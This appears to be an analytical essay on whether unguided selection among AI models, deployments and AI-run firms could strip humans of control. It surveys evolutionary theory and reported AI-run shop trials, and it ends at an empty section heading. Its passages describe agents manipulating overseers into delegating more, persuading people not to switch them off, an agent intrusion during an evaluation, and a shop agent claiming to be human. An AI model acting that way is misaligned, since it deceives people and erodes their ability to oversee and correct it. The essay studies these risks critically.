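# Whether blind selection alone could produce catastrophic AI influence

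## What the claim says and what it would take to be true

In blind selection, variants that leave more copies become more common without anyone aiming at that result. In AI, the variants are versions of models, of deployments (a model at work with a particular prompt, set of tools, permissions and role) and of organizations whose main decisions AI systems make. Developers build on some of these and abandon others, customers renew some contracts and cancel the rest, and investors put more money where the last round paid off. Several writers have argued that this selection could eventually take control of society away from humans, even if no AI wanted power and no person meant it to happen. This differs from the better-known worry that a superintelligent machine would plot a takeover.

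The idea is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. In June 1863 a New Zealand newspaper, The Press, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which the novelist Samuel Butler argued that usefulness to people shapes machines as natural selection shapes animals and plants. Butler's machines have no ambitions or wants; they gain ground because more people every day spend their working lives tending and improving them. Farmer and Belin (1991), in *Artificial Life*, expected organisms designed by humans to evolve extremely fast, because their reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control. They thought economic and political pressures would drive such organisms to match or exceed human complexity, and perhaps to compete with humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), explored how evolution could gradually eliminate every form of being that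 people care about, and thought that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy would prevent it. Most of the current debate uses the terms of Hendrycks (2023), *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, which applied to AI three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin had set out for living things.

### Selection with nobody selecting

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals in a population differ (variation), different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and offspring resemble their parents (inheritance). Lewontin at first required fitness itself to be heritable, but Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that this is stricter than necessary. If height is heritable and tall individuals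 leave more offspring than short ones, the next generation will be taller, even if height has no effect on the number of offspring from then on. Lewontin's later wording requires only that the variation be partly heritable. Fitness here means the number of copies or successors a variant leaves compared with its rivals, not its merit.

Selection can change the makeup of a population even when its members don't fight, run short of anything or have any wishes about the outcome. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria in a broth with more food than either can use, where one strain divides sooner than the other. Godfrey-Smith supplies numbers for a similar pair of types. Every individual splits into two, type A every day and type B every second day, so A multiplies by 2 each day and B by the square root of 2, about 1.41. If they start in equal numbers, after ten days there are 1,024 of type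 A for every 32 of type B, and type B has fallen from half of the population to 3%.

Genes are not essential either. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and accepted cultural as well as biological inheritance. He also describes experiments by Spiegelman and his colleagues in which an enzyme copied bare strands of RNA in a test tube and occasional errors produced mutants. In the presence of a chemical that hinders copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. At those rates, the ratio of mutant to ordinary RNA would grow more than a thousandfold in 41 minutes. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage. Fitness therefore depends on the environment, and an AI system's environment currently consists largely of people, including customers, managers, engineers and regulators.

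Removing bad variants does not by itself produce evolution. Godfrey-Smith imagines a population in which disease kills one type faster than another while nobody reproduces. The proportions shift, but he regards such culling as only part of natural selection and insufficient on its own. A company that withdraws its worst chatbots is also culling, and evolution follows only if the remaining chatbots leave successors that resemble them.

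The conditions are therefore rather easy to meet. Boudry and Friederich stress in *The Selfish Machine?* that they are minimal criteria, which real processes satisfy to varying degrees. Domesticated animals satisfy them too, and breeders have often used selection to make animals docile. So meeting the conditions doesn't by itself make selection among AI systems dangerous. The danger depends on who or what does the selecting, and on what basis.

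### Where catastrophe begins

Catastrophic influence here means disempowerment, in which humans irreversibly lose the ability to steer the economy, the state and their own prospects. A great deal of damage falls short of that. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterwards, people investigated the attack and still had the authority to decide whether such agents would run again.

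Large numbers of AI agents don't amount to disempowerment either. OpenAI also reported running some 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem involving the Navier–Stokes equations, but this gave the agents no power over people. An economy in which every office uses AI wouldn't disempower people, provided they can still change what the systems do and who controls them.

Dependence is harder to classify. Butler ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, the impossibility proved that human servitude had already begun. His test is too broad, because no modern city could give up its sewers, yet its residents decide where the pipes go and can dismiss the people who run them. Dependence becomes disempowerment when people also lose those decisions and can't take authority back even if they want to.

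A catastrophe by the definition above doesn't require anyone to die or even be unhappy. Butler thought humans would probably live better as the machines' domestic animals than they did in their wild state, and that would still be a catastrophe. Lo and Zhao's formal model tracks the size of the human population, which is a different measure, because humans could be numerous and still have no say in anything.

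### Three readings of "selection alone"

On the strict reading, no AI or person aims at anything relevant, and the outcome results entirely from some systems being copied more than others. Small examples of this kind of selection exist in software. Farmer and Belin describe VENUS, a simulation by Rasmussen and colleagues in which short programs mutate and compete for a computer's memory. Primitive self-copying programs that no programmer had written emerged from structured but random starting conditions. Outside such simulations, the strict reading is difficult to satisfy, since somebody nearly always decides to run a model and pays for the electricity. Lo and Zhao's model comes close where the AIs are concerned, because none of them intends to reproduce or reasons about human welfare, and behaviour spreads only through differences in reproductive success. But the humans in the model respond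 to failures by restoring some systems and leaving others down, and some of them choose carefully which to restore.

On the moderate reading, people can choose AI systems one at a time, for sensible local reasons, as long as nobody chooses the combined result. In Hendrycks's example of how this might happen, a firm's AI produces good advertisements from detailed instructions for a year, so the firm stops writing them. Later the firm gives the AI access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. A manager approves each of these steps without anyone approving an economy in which most firms have taken them.

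Godfrey-Smith would still call this selection, even with so much human choice in it. He argues that the division between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology, and that preference plays a causal role in many cases that everyone calls natural. Boudry and Friederich put far more weight on the presence of a chooser, and treat direction by intelligent agents as the most important way in which AI evolution differs from the standard Darwinian case. The two positions are compatible. Peahens' preferences, for example, strongly influence the peacock's tail, and peacocks still evolve by selection. On the moderate reading, the outcome likewise depends on what buyers of AI want and how much they can see of what they are getting.

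On the mixed reading, selection produces AIs with aims of their own, which then gain power by planning. Hendrycks shifts to this reading when he describes power-seeking agents that deliberately manipulate their overseers into delegating more, and agents that persuade people never to switch them off. Such agents would be dangerous however they arose. Boudry and Friederich distinguish selection from instrumental convergence, the argument that staying in operation and acquiring resources help with almost any goal, so a capable planner may pursue both even if nothing like natural selection shaped it. One way to tell the readings apart is to imagine the same population of AIs, with the same record of unequal copying, but without the ability to plan around the people in charge. If humans would still lose control, selection was sufficient; otherwise, the AIs that selection produced needed to plan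 in order to take power.

This distinction can be hard to draw, because selection can produce systems that behave as though they had an aim. If companion chatbots survive by keeping their users, later versions may discourage people from leaving even though they don't represent keeping users as a goal. Such behaviour belongs under the strict or moderate reading until there is evidence that it results from planning.

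The claim that blind selection alone could disempower humans is true if either the strict or the moderate reading is true. The mixed reading is alarming but does not support the claim. Of the strict and moderate readings, the moderate one deserves most of the attention. Lo and Zhao note that humans still have considerable influence over which AI systems get deployed, funded and replicated, and any realistic account has to start from that fact.

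### Objections, and an order for the questions

Critics tend to say that selection is too slow. Natural selection in biology often needs hundreds or thousands of years to change a population noticeably. Hendrycks replies that the number of generations matters, not the number of years, and that AI generations (for a model family, one cycle of training and deployment) can be short. He is right, but the growth advantage, the proportion by which one variant outgrows another in each generation, matters as much. If the winner leaves *m* successors for each one the loser leaves, the ratio of losers to winners after *t* generations is its starting value divided by *m* to the power *t*. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which one type of pollen has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over another, so the ratio falls tenfold in 2.3 generations. With an advantage of 1%, the same fall takes about 231 generations.

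Another objection is that the process is uncoordinated. Millions of AI systems that work for rival firms under different instructions are not a unified group, and it is unclear how they could end up in charge. The broth example shows that one strain can fill a pot without any coordination, but some further mechanism is needed to explain how being common would lead to being in control.

Another objection is that people, unlike blind selection, can plan ahead. Boudry and Friederich develop this objection by comparing AI development to domestication, in which buyers and engineers can deliberately select for obedience. They argue that even a ruthlessly competitive market need not favour ruthless AI, but accept that superintelligent AIs that reproduced on their own, without human supervision, could pose a grave danger. Lo and Zhao's results suggest a more conditional answer. In their model, selection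 can favour AI that helps humans if people accurately direct their support to the systems that help them and AI lineages continue to need that support, though either condition may erode.

Someone who has to judge the claim can take the questions in this order.

1. Do AI systems, deployments or AI-run organizations vary, pass on their traits and leave unequal numbers of successors? If none of them does, there is no selection and the claim fails at once. The answer may differ from one to another, and the levels can conflict. In the mould *Aspergillus*, Lewontin reports, a mutant particle crowds out the normal kind inside the cell, but a mould that carries only the mutant dies. A deployment that spreads quickly could similarly ruin the firm that runs it.
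2. Is the selection blind? If one authority set the criteria for the whole population and controlled which systems reproduced, the result would be that authority's decision, or its mistake. The danger might remain, but the claim would be false.
3. Does selection favour traits that move decisions away from humans? If it favours systems that leave decisions with people, it protects them. Lo and Zhao's distinctions are useful here: helpful behaviour may emerge and then fade, or it may last and still be too little for humans to survive. A "no" defeats the claim only if the helpful behaviour both lasts and suffices.
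4. Is selection strong and fast enough to matter? A "no" weakens the claim without refuting it. Weak selection leaves people more time, and deliberate redesign may swamp it, since engineers replace whole systems and borrow from competitors in ways that tangle the lines of descent.
5. Can influence add up without coordination? If not, the world may fill with AI that humans continue to run, and anyone who still expects disempowerment must bring in planning AIs, which means falling back on the mixed reading.
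6. Would the process carry on against people who saw it coming and tried to stop it? If they could halt and undo it at every stage, the loss of control is reversible and so not catastrophic in the sense defined above, even if they chose to let it run.
7. Could any observation distinguish blind selection from deliberate design, or from planning by the AIs themselves? A "no" here would not make the claim false. It would leave nobody with grounds for preferring it to those rival explanations of the same events.

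## Checking whether AI systems, deployments and AI-run organizations can evolve

Whether AI satisfies Lewontin's conditions depends on what counts as an individual and what counts as its offspring. Engineers at OpenAI built GPT-5. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-4 did not produce it by competing with other models in the wild and leaving slightly altered copies of itself. But an office that adopts another office's chatbot, with the same instructions and the same access to files, has made a copy in a fairly plain sense. The table applies the conditions to model families, deployments and AI-run organizations.

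| | Model families | Deployments | AI-run organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a copy | A successor that developers build from an earlier model's design, data or outputs | Another installation with the same model, prompt, tools and permissions | A new branch or firm with the same AI manager and instructions, or a rival's imitation |
| Where variation comes from | Changes in design and data, and chance in training | Edits to prompts, new tools, wider or narrower permissions | Different instructions, owners, staff, places and trades |
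| How faithfully traits pass on | Files copy exactly, but retraining keeps some traits and alters others | Almost exactly, until the developer replaces the underlying model | Exactly for the software, poorly for staff, premises and reputation |
| What decides which variants multiply | Developers' plans, capital, computing power and users' demand | Renewals, managers' approval and shared templates | Profit, investors' money and the owner's reasons for running it |

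The entry on copies of models needs some defence, because a successor may share no parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) with its predecessor. Lo and Zhao count distillation, in which a new model learns from an older one's outputs, as a way for a lineage to replicate. A thought experiment by Daniel Dennett raises a similar question in biology. It appears in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), a review of a book by Godfrey-Smith. A couple, Herb and Alice, sequence their genomes, mix the two sequences in a computer, synthesize the resulting DNA and grow a child, Hal, from it. Dennett thinks Hal is their offspring because the information reached him. Godfrey-Smith agrees about Hal, but bases this on the re-creation of the parents' structure in a new generation. On either view, a distilled model can be an offspring of the older model,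 provided it resembles that model because it learned from it.

Model families and deployments both meet the minimal conditions for evolution: they vary, pass on traits and leave unequal numbers of successors. AI-run organizations also vary, and their owners could copy them, but the few trials so far have produced no evidence that the more successful ones leave more copies.

### Selection as a matter of degree

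Knowing that a population meets the minimal conditions is little help in predicting how much it will evolve. In the 2009 book that Dennett reviewed, Godfrey-Smith therefore placed each population in a "Darwinian space", whose axes measure the properties that affect its evolution. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists the properties he proposed: fidelity of heredity, abundance of variation, competitive interaction, smoothness of the fitness landscape, and the degree to which reproductive success depends on an individual's own characteristics. Paradigm cases, which can evolve novel and useful structures, score high on several of these at once. Boudry and Friederich add whether inheritance is vertical (from a few parents) or horizontal (from contemporaries).

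Nobody has measured these properties for AI. The scores below are rough judgements from how people build, sell and copy such systems.

| Scale | Model families | Deployments | AI-run organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | Intermediate | High | Low for the whole firm, high for its software |
| Smoothness of the landscape | Uneven, though engineers can leap | Uneven | Probably rugged |
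| Vertical inheritance | Intermediate | Low | Low |
| Success due to own features | Intermediate | Low to intermediate | Low so far |

Fidelity matters because sloppy copying destroys improvements faster than they accumulate. Deployments are easy to copy accurately, since a prompt is text and a list of permissions is a short file. But perfect copying produces no variation. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as marginal cases because they multiply without any source of variation. They also object that Hendrycks doesn't say where the mutations in AI would come from, or whether they would be small errors or large redesigns. In current systems, deliberate changes are a much more likely source than copying errors, because a company can check a copied file against the original and its engineers frequently change prompts and training data.

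A fitness landscape is smooth when a small change in a trait causes a small change in the number of successors. On a rugged landscape, a population climbs the nearest peak and gets stuck, because every small step from there leads down. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* proposes extending the mathematics of such landscapes to cover modularisation, communication and collaboration, which engineers can use but genetic systems lack. For example, a developer can avoid getting stuck by combining working parts of two designs, which skips the bad intermediate versions. This helps model families improve, but it also makes their history look more like engineering than evolution.

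The landscape for deployments is probably uneven. Rewording a prompt often changes little, while giving a deployment permission to make payments may change its whole job. O'Connor's main criticism of Darwinian spaces applies here. She compares a landscape that is moderately bumpy throughout with one that is half flat and half jagged. Averaging could give both the same score, although their populations would evolve quite differently. Godfrey-Smith concedes that the scores may be only high, intermediate or low, and he treats the space as a heuristic.

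Horizontal inheritance is common in all three populations. Developers adopt each other's published methods, offices swap prompts, and firms imitate their rivals. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection applies less well as lineages mix. This seems right for whole lineages, but a single trait can still spread across mixed lineages. If firms that let software pay invoices without a signature do well, others can copy only that permission. The permission then has a clearer line of descent than the deployments that carry it.

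AI perhaps departs furthest from the paradigm in how much an individual's success depends on its own features. O'Connor contrasts an animal that does well because of its limb length with one that dies in a lightning strike. If most differences in success come from accidents like the lightning strike, the population drifts at random. A customer may cancel a good AI assistant because their business is closing, and a mediocre assistant may spread because it comes bundled with office software.

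The cells of an animal are in a similar position. However well a skin cell works, it leaves no descendants in the next generation of animals, because only germ-line cells do. Godfrey-Smith calls the evolution of such arrangements "de-Darwinizing" because the larger unit curtails the evolution of its parts. A company that decides centrally which assistants its departments may use curtails the evolution of its deployments in much the same way.

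### Whether whole AI systems are units of selection

The engineer Eric Drexler objects that selection in AI acts on parameters and training procedures, not on whole systems whose survival is at stake. An animal that fails to protect itself usually leaves fewer young, so animals have evolved fear and hunger. In ordinary training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts parameters to improve performance on a task. Keeping a training procedure because it gives good results doesn't reward a program for resisting deletion.

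This is right about training, but it leaves out what happens after a system's release. Boudry and Friederich note that organisms are also too short-lived to be the lasting units of biological evolution. Stretches of DNA persist as copies after the bodies that carried them die. A body still matters to selection because its behaviour affects how many copies of its genes continue. Similarly, if a companion chatbot keeps its users and the developer therefore reuses the data and methods behind its manner, the chatbot's behaviour has affected which parameters and procedures leave successors.

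Drexler's objection is therefore a strong argument against quickly concluding that selection gives AI systems a survival instinct. It is a much weaker argument against the moderate reading of the claim, that traits which win renewals spread even if no system tries to stay in use.

### Separating selection from other change

Even where selection occurs, it may not explain a trend. A population can change because some variants leave more successors, or because successors differ from their predecessors in a consistent direction. The Price equation, named after George Price, adds the two:

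change in the average trait = effect of unequal reproduction + effect of change within lineages

In symbols:

*W* × Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* × Δ*z*)

Here *z* is the value of a trait in one variant, for example the share of decisions that a deployment makes without human approval. The variant leaves *w* successors, and *W* is the average of *w* across the population. Δ*z* is the average difference in the trait between a variant and its successors, and Δ*Z* is the change in the population's average. Cov is covariance, which is positive if variants with high values of the trait tend to leave more successors. E is an average over all the variants. Each variant's Δ*z* is multiplied by its *w* before averaging, so a change counts for more in a variant that leaves more successors.

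The equation is true by definition and predicts nothing about the next generation. Nettle (2020) argues in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* that it is useful for showing how much of a past change was due to selection. In genetics the second term is usually close to zero, because DNA is copied accurately and mutations are not biased towards usefulness. A sustained trend in a gene-based trait is therefore good evidence of selection. Culture is different, because people often alter what they learn in a consistent direction.

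Nettle demonstrated this with simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, in which each newcomer learned from five members of the previous generation. In one simulation, singers with simpler songs attracted more learners, and songs became simpler through selection. In another, learners picked teachers at random but forgot some of the complications, and songs again became simpler. Nettle then made complex songs more prestigious, so that selection favoured complexity, but forgetting outweighed prestige and songs still became simpler. The graphs of average complexity look almost identical for all three simulations.

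AI could easily produce the same ambiguity. If every developer gave each new version more autonomy than the last, and all versions left equal numbers of successors, autonomy would rise throughout the population without any selection. Nettle's singer example also shows that the analysis can handle individuals with several ancestors, as long as the analyst knows who influenced whom and how strongly. Establishing this for commercial AI would require a lot of information.

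### Why companies may hardly evolve

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, used a simple form of the equation to argue that competition isn't enough to make companies evolve. Companies sometimes spin off new ones, and go bankrupt if they are incompetent, but much of a company's character comes from its senior people, who can't be copied into a new company. If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations. For example, if each new company kept half of whatever distinguished its parent, only a sixteenth would remain after four generations.

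DNA is copied far more accurately. Yudkowsky puts its error rate at about one per hundred million bases per generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can take 768 generations to spread and still be there for other genes to build on. He sees bankruptcy as mostly culling, like the early death of unstable stars. People design the complicated features of companies, and bankruptcy then filters the companies slightly.

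However, his conclusion is about complex adaptations, and evolution can matter without producing any. A reader's comment beneath the essay describes tiny self-copying robots with a circuit that shuts off their reproduction. If a mutation breaks the circuit in one robot, its descendants can multiply without limit, so one step of selection is enough for disaster. Humans might lose control through a similarly simple change. A habit of asking for fewer approvals could spread through an economy without hundreds of generations of refinement, provided something copies the habit reliably and it brings an advantage.

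Economists have long argued that firms can change by selection on those weaker terms. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that firms with positive profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever their managers were thinking. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where travellers will still be driving, even though none of them planned their route.

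Alchian's example about wages bears more directly on AI. Suppose wages rise and every businessman says he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital still have lower costs and a better chance of survival, so the average surviving firm uses less labour. Cheap AI could similarly shrink human work as a share of the economy even if no manager replaced anyone, because firms that already relied on AI outlasted the others.

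Such sorting needs no offspring, but Alchian also proposed a form of inheritance, in which firms imitate what successful firms seem to have in common and imperfect imitation produces new variants. This answers Yudkowsky only partly, because imitators may copy the wrong thing. If a firm succeeded without knowing why, its rivals are unlikely to know either. Alchian also warned how much luck can look like merit. In an example he took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off to toss coins, and each pair plays until the score is level again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A business may likewise have lasted a century through luck.

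Sociologists gave selection among organizations a different foundation. In *The Population Ecology of Organizations*, Hannan and Freeman (1977) argued that organizations face strong pressures against changing their structure. If existing organizations adapt poorly, much of the change in a population must come from some kinds of organization replacing others. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) used a formal model, rather than a survey of firms, to derive a theorem that selection favours inertia, so median inertia rises over time in a closed population. In the model, the effect is stronger where organizations are intricate and opaque.

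Inertia makes an organization resemble its own past, but it doesn't make the organization's offshoots resemble it. Dennett's review suggests treating the difference between persistence and replication as a further gradient in Darwinian space. Ordinary firms are towards the persistence end, with some copying through spin-offs and imitation. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* warns against inferring from the long life of a cultural practice that people copy it faithfully. In business, for example, people who face the same tax rules may independently arrive at the same bookkeeping. Alchian and the population ecologists make a good case that selection changes which firms exist, but this does little to answer Yudkowsky's doubt about long chains of inherited improvements.

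### Firms whose manager can be duplicated

The most memorable part of the objection doesn't apply to an AI-run firm, because its chief executive can be copied. An owner could copy the model, its instructions and its records to a second firm in minutes. The owner could also give fifty branches slightly different instructions, keep the most profitable instructions, and repeat this every month. The AI managers of these branches would satisfy Lewontin's conditions at least as clearly as many living things do.

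The firm as a whole is harder to copy. The second branch needs its own premises, suppliers, employees and reputation, and instructions that worked in one neighbourhood may fail in another. The manager's traits also depend on its records and how well it uses them, and a copy inherits any gaps in those records.

Exact copying can also leave almost no heritable variation for selection to act on. Yudkowsky raised this problem when discussing a proposal to encrypt the building instructions of tiny machines so that any error would scramble them. A thousand firms that licensed the same AI manager and never altered its instructions would have similarly little variation among their managers. The firms could also fail together, since Lo and Zhao note that copies with shared parameters and infrastructure are open to the same shocks. When the developer replaces the model, all thousand managers change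 at once, which is change within lineages in the Price equation.

Because software can be copied exactly, the objection doesn't apply to the firm's software as long as someone keeps supplying variants. AI managers are therefore better candidates for evolution at present than AI-run firms.

### AI-run businesses in practice and in law

The best-documented trials come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests how well AI agents run real businesses. It first worked with the AI company Anthropic on a vending machine in Anthropic's offices. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the AI running it lost money at first, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into steep discounts. Another Andon Labs vending machine went bankrupt after Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated it into giving away its stock, according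 to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, on a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. The company put an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, in charge of the business and gave it $100,000 and a corporate credit card. According to The News International's *Study reveals AI retail agent runs $100k shop in San Francisco*, Luna advertised for staff, held interviews and chose two employees. It also hired painters by telephone. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian account of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for the busy weekend. The shop had lost about $13,000 by then, and Luna calculated that it needed to take in about $500 a day to break even.

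In August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written and needed a reminder. When the news site SFGATE visited in September, it found no customers and a shop that was losing money fast, according to Slashdot.

Andon Labs has also given an agent called Mona a lease, a budget and operational authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered the café's first two weeks, but such a short period at a well-publicized novelty is weak evidence of how well Mona manages it. One failing shop is also weak evidence, because a human manager might have done no better with the same rent and location.

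The trials are more informative about reproduction. Andon Labs went on from vending machines to a shop and a café, although the early machines had lost money. Its founders said in Observer that they want to measure what AI can handle and have no plans for a chain of AI-run shops. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the start-up. On either account, the company repeats the experiment for reasons other than the shop's profits. Alchian's test of survival won't apply to these businesses until their backers copy the profitable ones and let the unprofitable ones close.

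The law gives AI managers considerable freedom in practice but little formal standing. Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, requires every company director to be a natural person, and British law requires at least one to be. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a gap in American rules for limited liability companies would let a founder bind such a company to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other scholars dispute that this would work.

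Andon Labs did not need to test the argument, because it is the legal employer of the shop's staff. bzh.life reports that people at the company handle personnel matters such as pay when Luna cancels a shift. An AI can therefore already make most of a firm's decisions if people or their companies hold the legal positions and are responsible for the results. Copying Luna's software takes minutes, but opening a second shop would still require somebody to sign the lease.

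## Finding out who does the selecting

People who sign the lease for a second AI-run shop, engineers who pick a model to build on, and customers who renew a subscription all help decide which AI systems get copied. Hendrycks expects competition to leave them with less and less real choice. Boudry and Friederich think these people are more like dog breeders, who can select for obedience and usually get it.

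### From competition to selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that competition among firms and militaries may weaken safety measures until natural selection is a dominant force in AI development. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concludes from both claims that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

Hendrycks imagines a case in which the premise about competition would be false. A laboratory called OpenMind discovers a simple algorithm for human-level intelligence and sells it so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop a rival. OpenMind's researchers then determine what nearly all advanced AI is like, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. Hendrycks thinks this highly improbable. He expects many firms to adapt many AIs, some with looser rules than others. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told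 not to get caught, so the second will sometimes succeed where the first can't. Careful developers don't solve the problem, because their AIs lose ground to those of less careful rivals. He accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent this competition.

Hendrycks takes his historical evidence from game-playing programs. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero started with only the basic rules of chess and learned the rest by playing against itself. It could easily have beaten Deep Blue, and the same method works for other games, but people find it much harder to tell why it makes a move. Hendrycks sees this as part of a trend in which competition erodes safety. The example shows that developers will give up some understanding in return for performance. It is weaker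 evidence that selection dominates, because researchers made this trade knowingly, and the same change could have happened because a few laboratories deliberately switched methods.

The evidence for the premise about selfishness comes largely from animals. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself. Altruism can evolve where it benefits relatives or others return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that these mechanisms will protect humans from AIs that surpass them at everything.

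He has a better argument that doesn't rely on lions. If one AI system is easy to switch off and another is so entangled in a company's daily work that switching it off would be expensive, the entangled one is more likely to be running years later, even if neither has any preference about it. This could happen under the strict or the moderate reading of the claim. But it is only culling unless entanglement also spreads, for instance because other companies copy the entangled system's design.

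### What counts as selfish

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it increases the spread of an organism's or AI's own information, often at the expense of others, even if there is no selfish intent. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat both ant and fluke. Hendrycks says that when an AI automates a task and leaves somebody jobless, this too is often selfish behaviour without any intent. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, calls traits selfish if they expand AIs' influence at humans' expense. Its examples include AIs that help people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to interpret.

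This definition is broad enough to include the word processor, which spread through offices and put typists out of work. Influential AIs could therefore all be selfish in this sense while people remained in charge of them. But Hendrycks also takes his conclusion to mean that such AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans. That doesn't follow, because the definition leaves out motives. An invoicing program can replace every clerk in a firm and still do what the owner asks.

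Boudry and Friederich use "selfish" in its more ordinary sense. They call an AI that understands its own situation selfish to the extent that its continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Hendrycks could therefore be right about behaviour and his critics about motives. The difference matters because the strict and moderate readings depend only on behaviour. Showing that AI will never want power would refute the mixed reading but barely weaken the other two.

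### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through his argument. They say he establishes that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, which breeding also meets, and then draws conclusions that hold only for unguided selection. Like Godfrey-Smith, Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as theoretically unimportant. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference is decisive for predicting which traits will spread.

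Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. People often kill dogs that attack humans, or keep them from breeding, and many breeds are meek and obedient as a result. Selection also acts on lions, with nearly the opposite result. Biologists commonly call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard AI is domesticated too, because people decide which systems to develop, approve and release. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out systems that show signs of deceit or a hunger for dominance. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who expects systems that serve people even slightly better to multiply at the expense of the rest.

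They add that domesticated doesn't mean safe. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI for lethality. Control of reproduction can also be partial. Most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists regard their domestication as incomplete.

Domestication also doesn't require a plan. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder works towards a goal, from unconscious selection, in which people simply favour certain animals. A shepherd who keeps the puppies of his best dog may change the breed over a lifetime without meaning to. Domestication may not even require human control. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, point out that domestic species have emerged from a greater variety of interactions than the usual picture of domestication as a human achievement allows. A population's domestic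 status is therefore poor evidence that anyone steered it.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, offers a different argument for docile AI. He argues that living things have values because they must constantly rebuild themselves or die. A thirsty animal searches for water, whereas a river in a drought does nothing to refill itself. In his terms, language models are "allopoietic" (they produce outputs for others) and "allotelic" (their goals come from users' prompts). He concludes that they have no drive of their own to survive, compete or dominate.

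This is a reasonable account of why a chatbot waits for the next question. It is less reassuring about an agent whose prompt tells it to run a shop at a profit for three years, because a goal supplied by someone else can still occupy an AI for a long time and lead it to take over more and more decisions. Heylighen's argument, like the one about dogs, is mainly about motives, and an AI that exists to please its users will take over their decisions if that pleases them.

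### Whether markets breed for safety

Buyers who each choose sensibly can together produce a result that none of them wanted. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge this, and examine how often competition has made older technologies more dangerous. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce standards and accidents damage an airline's reputation. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, the airline's security failures led to costly legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced, although critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards.

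These cases disprove the idea that ruthless competition always favours ruthless or dangerous products. People were protected because everyone could see a crash, investigators could trace it to a company, and the company paid for it. A gradual loss of human control might meet none of these conditions. If a bank's AI stops asking staff to approve loans, nothing crashes and the bank saves money. The staff and perhaps the borrowers lose influence, but they didn't choose the software.

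Boudry and Friederich discuss two other ways in which AI differs from aircraft and reactors. Regulators of reactors can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas general-purpose AI could fail in countless ways. Boudry and Friederich reply that more uses also bring more tests and more criteria for AI to satisfy. They also acknowledge that engineers understand far less about how AI works inside, but reply that plant breeders worked for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked. Breeding sometimes went wrong and produced poisonous potatoes, but ignorance of genetics didn't make breeding favour selfishness.

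The potato example is fair about selfish motives. But the moderate reading requires only that buyers prefer AI that interrupts them less often and that they can't easily see what they are giving up.

### Breeders and ecosystems

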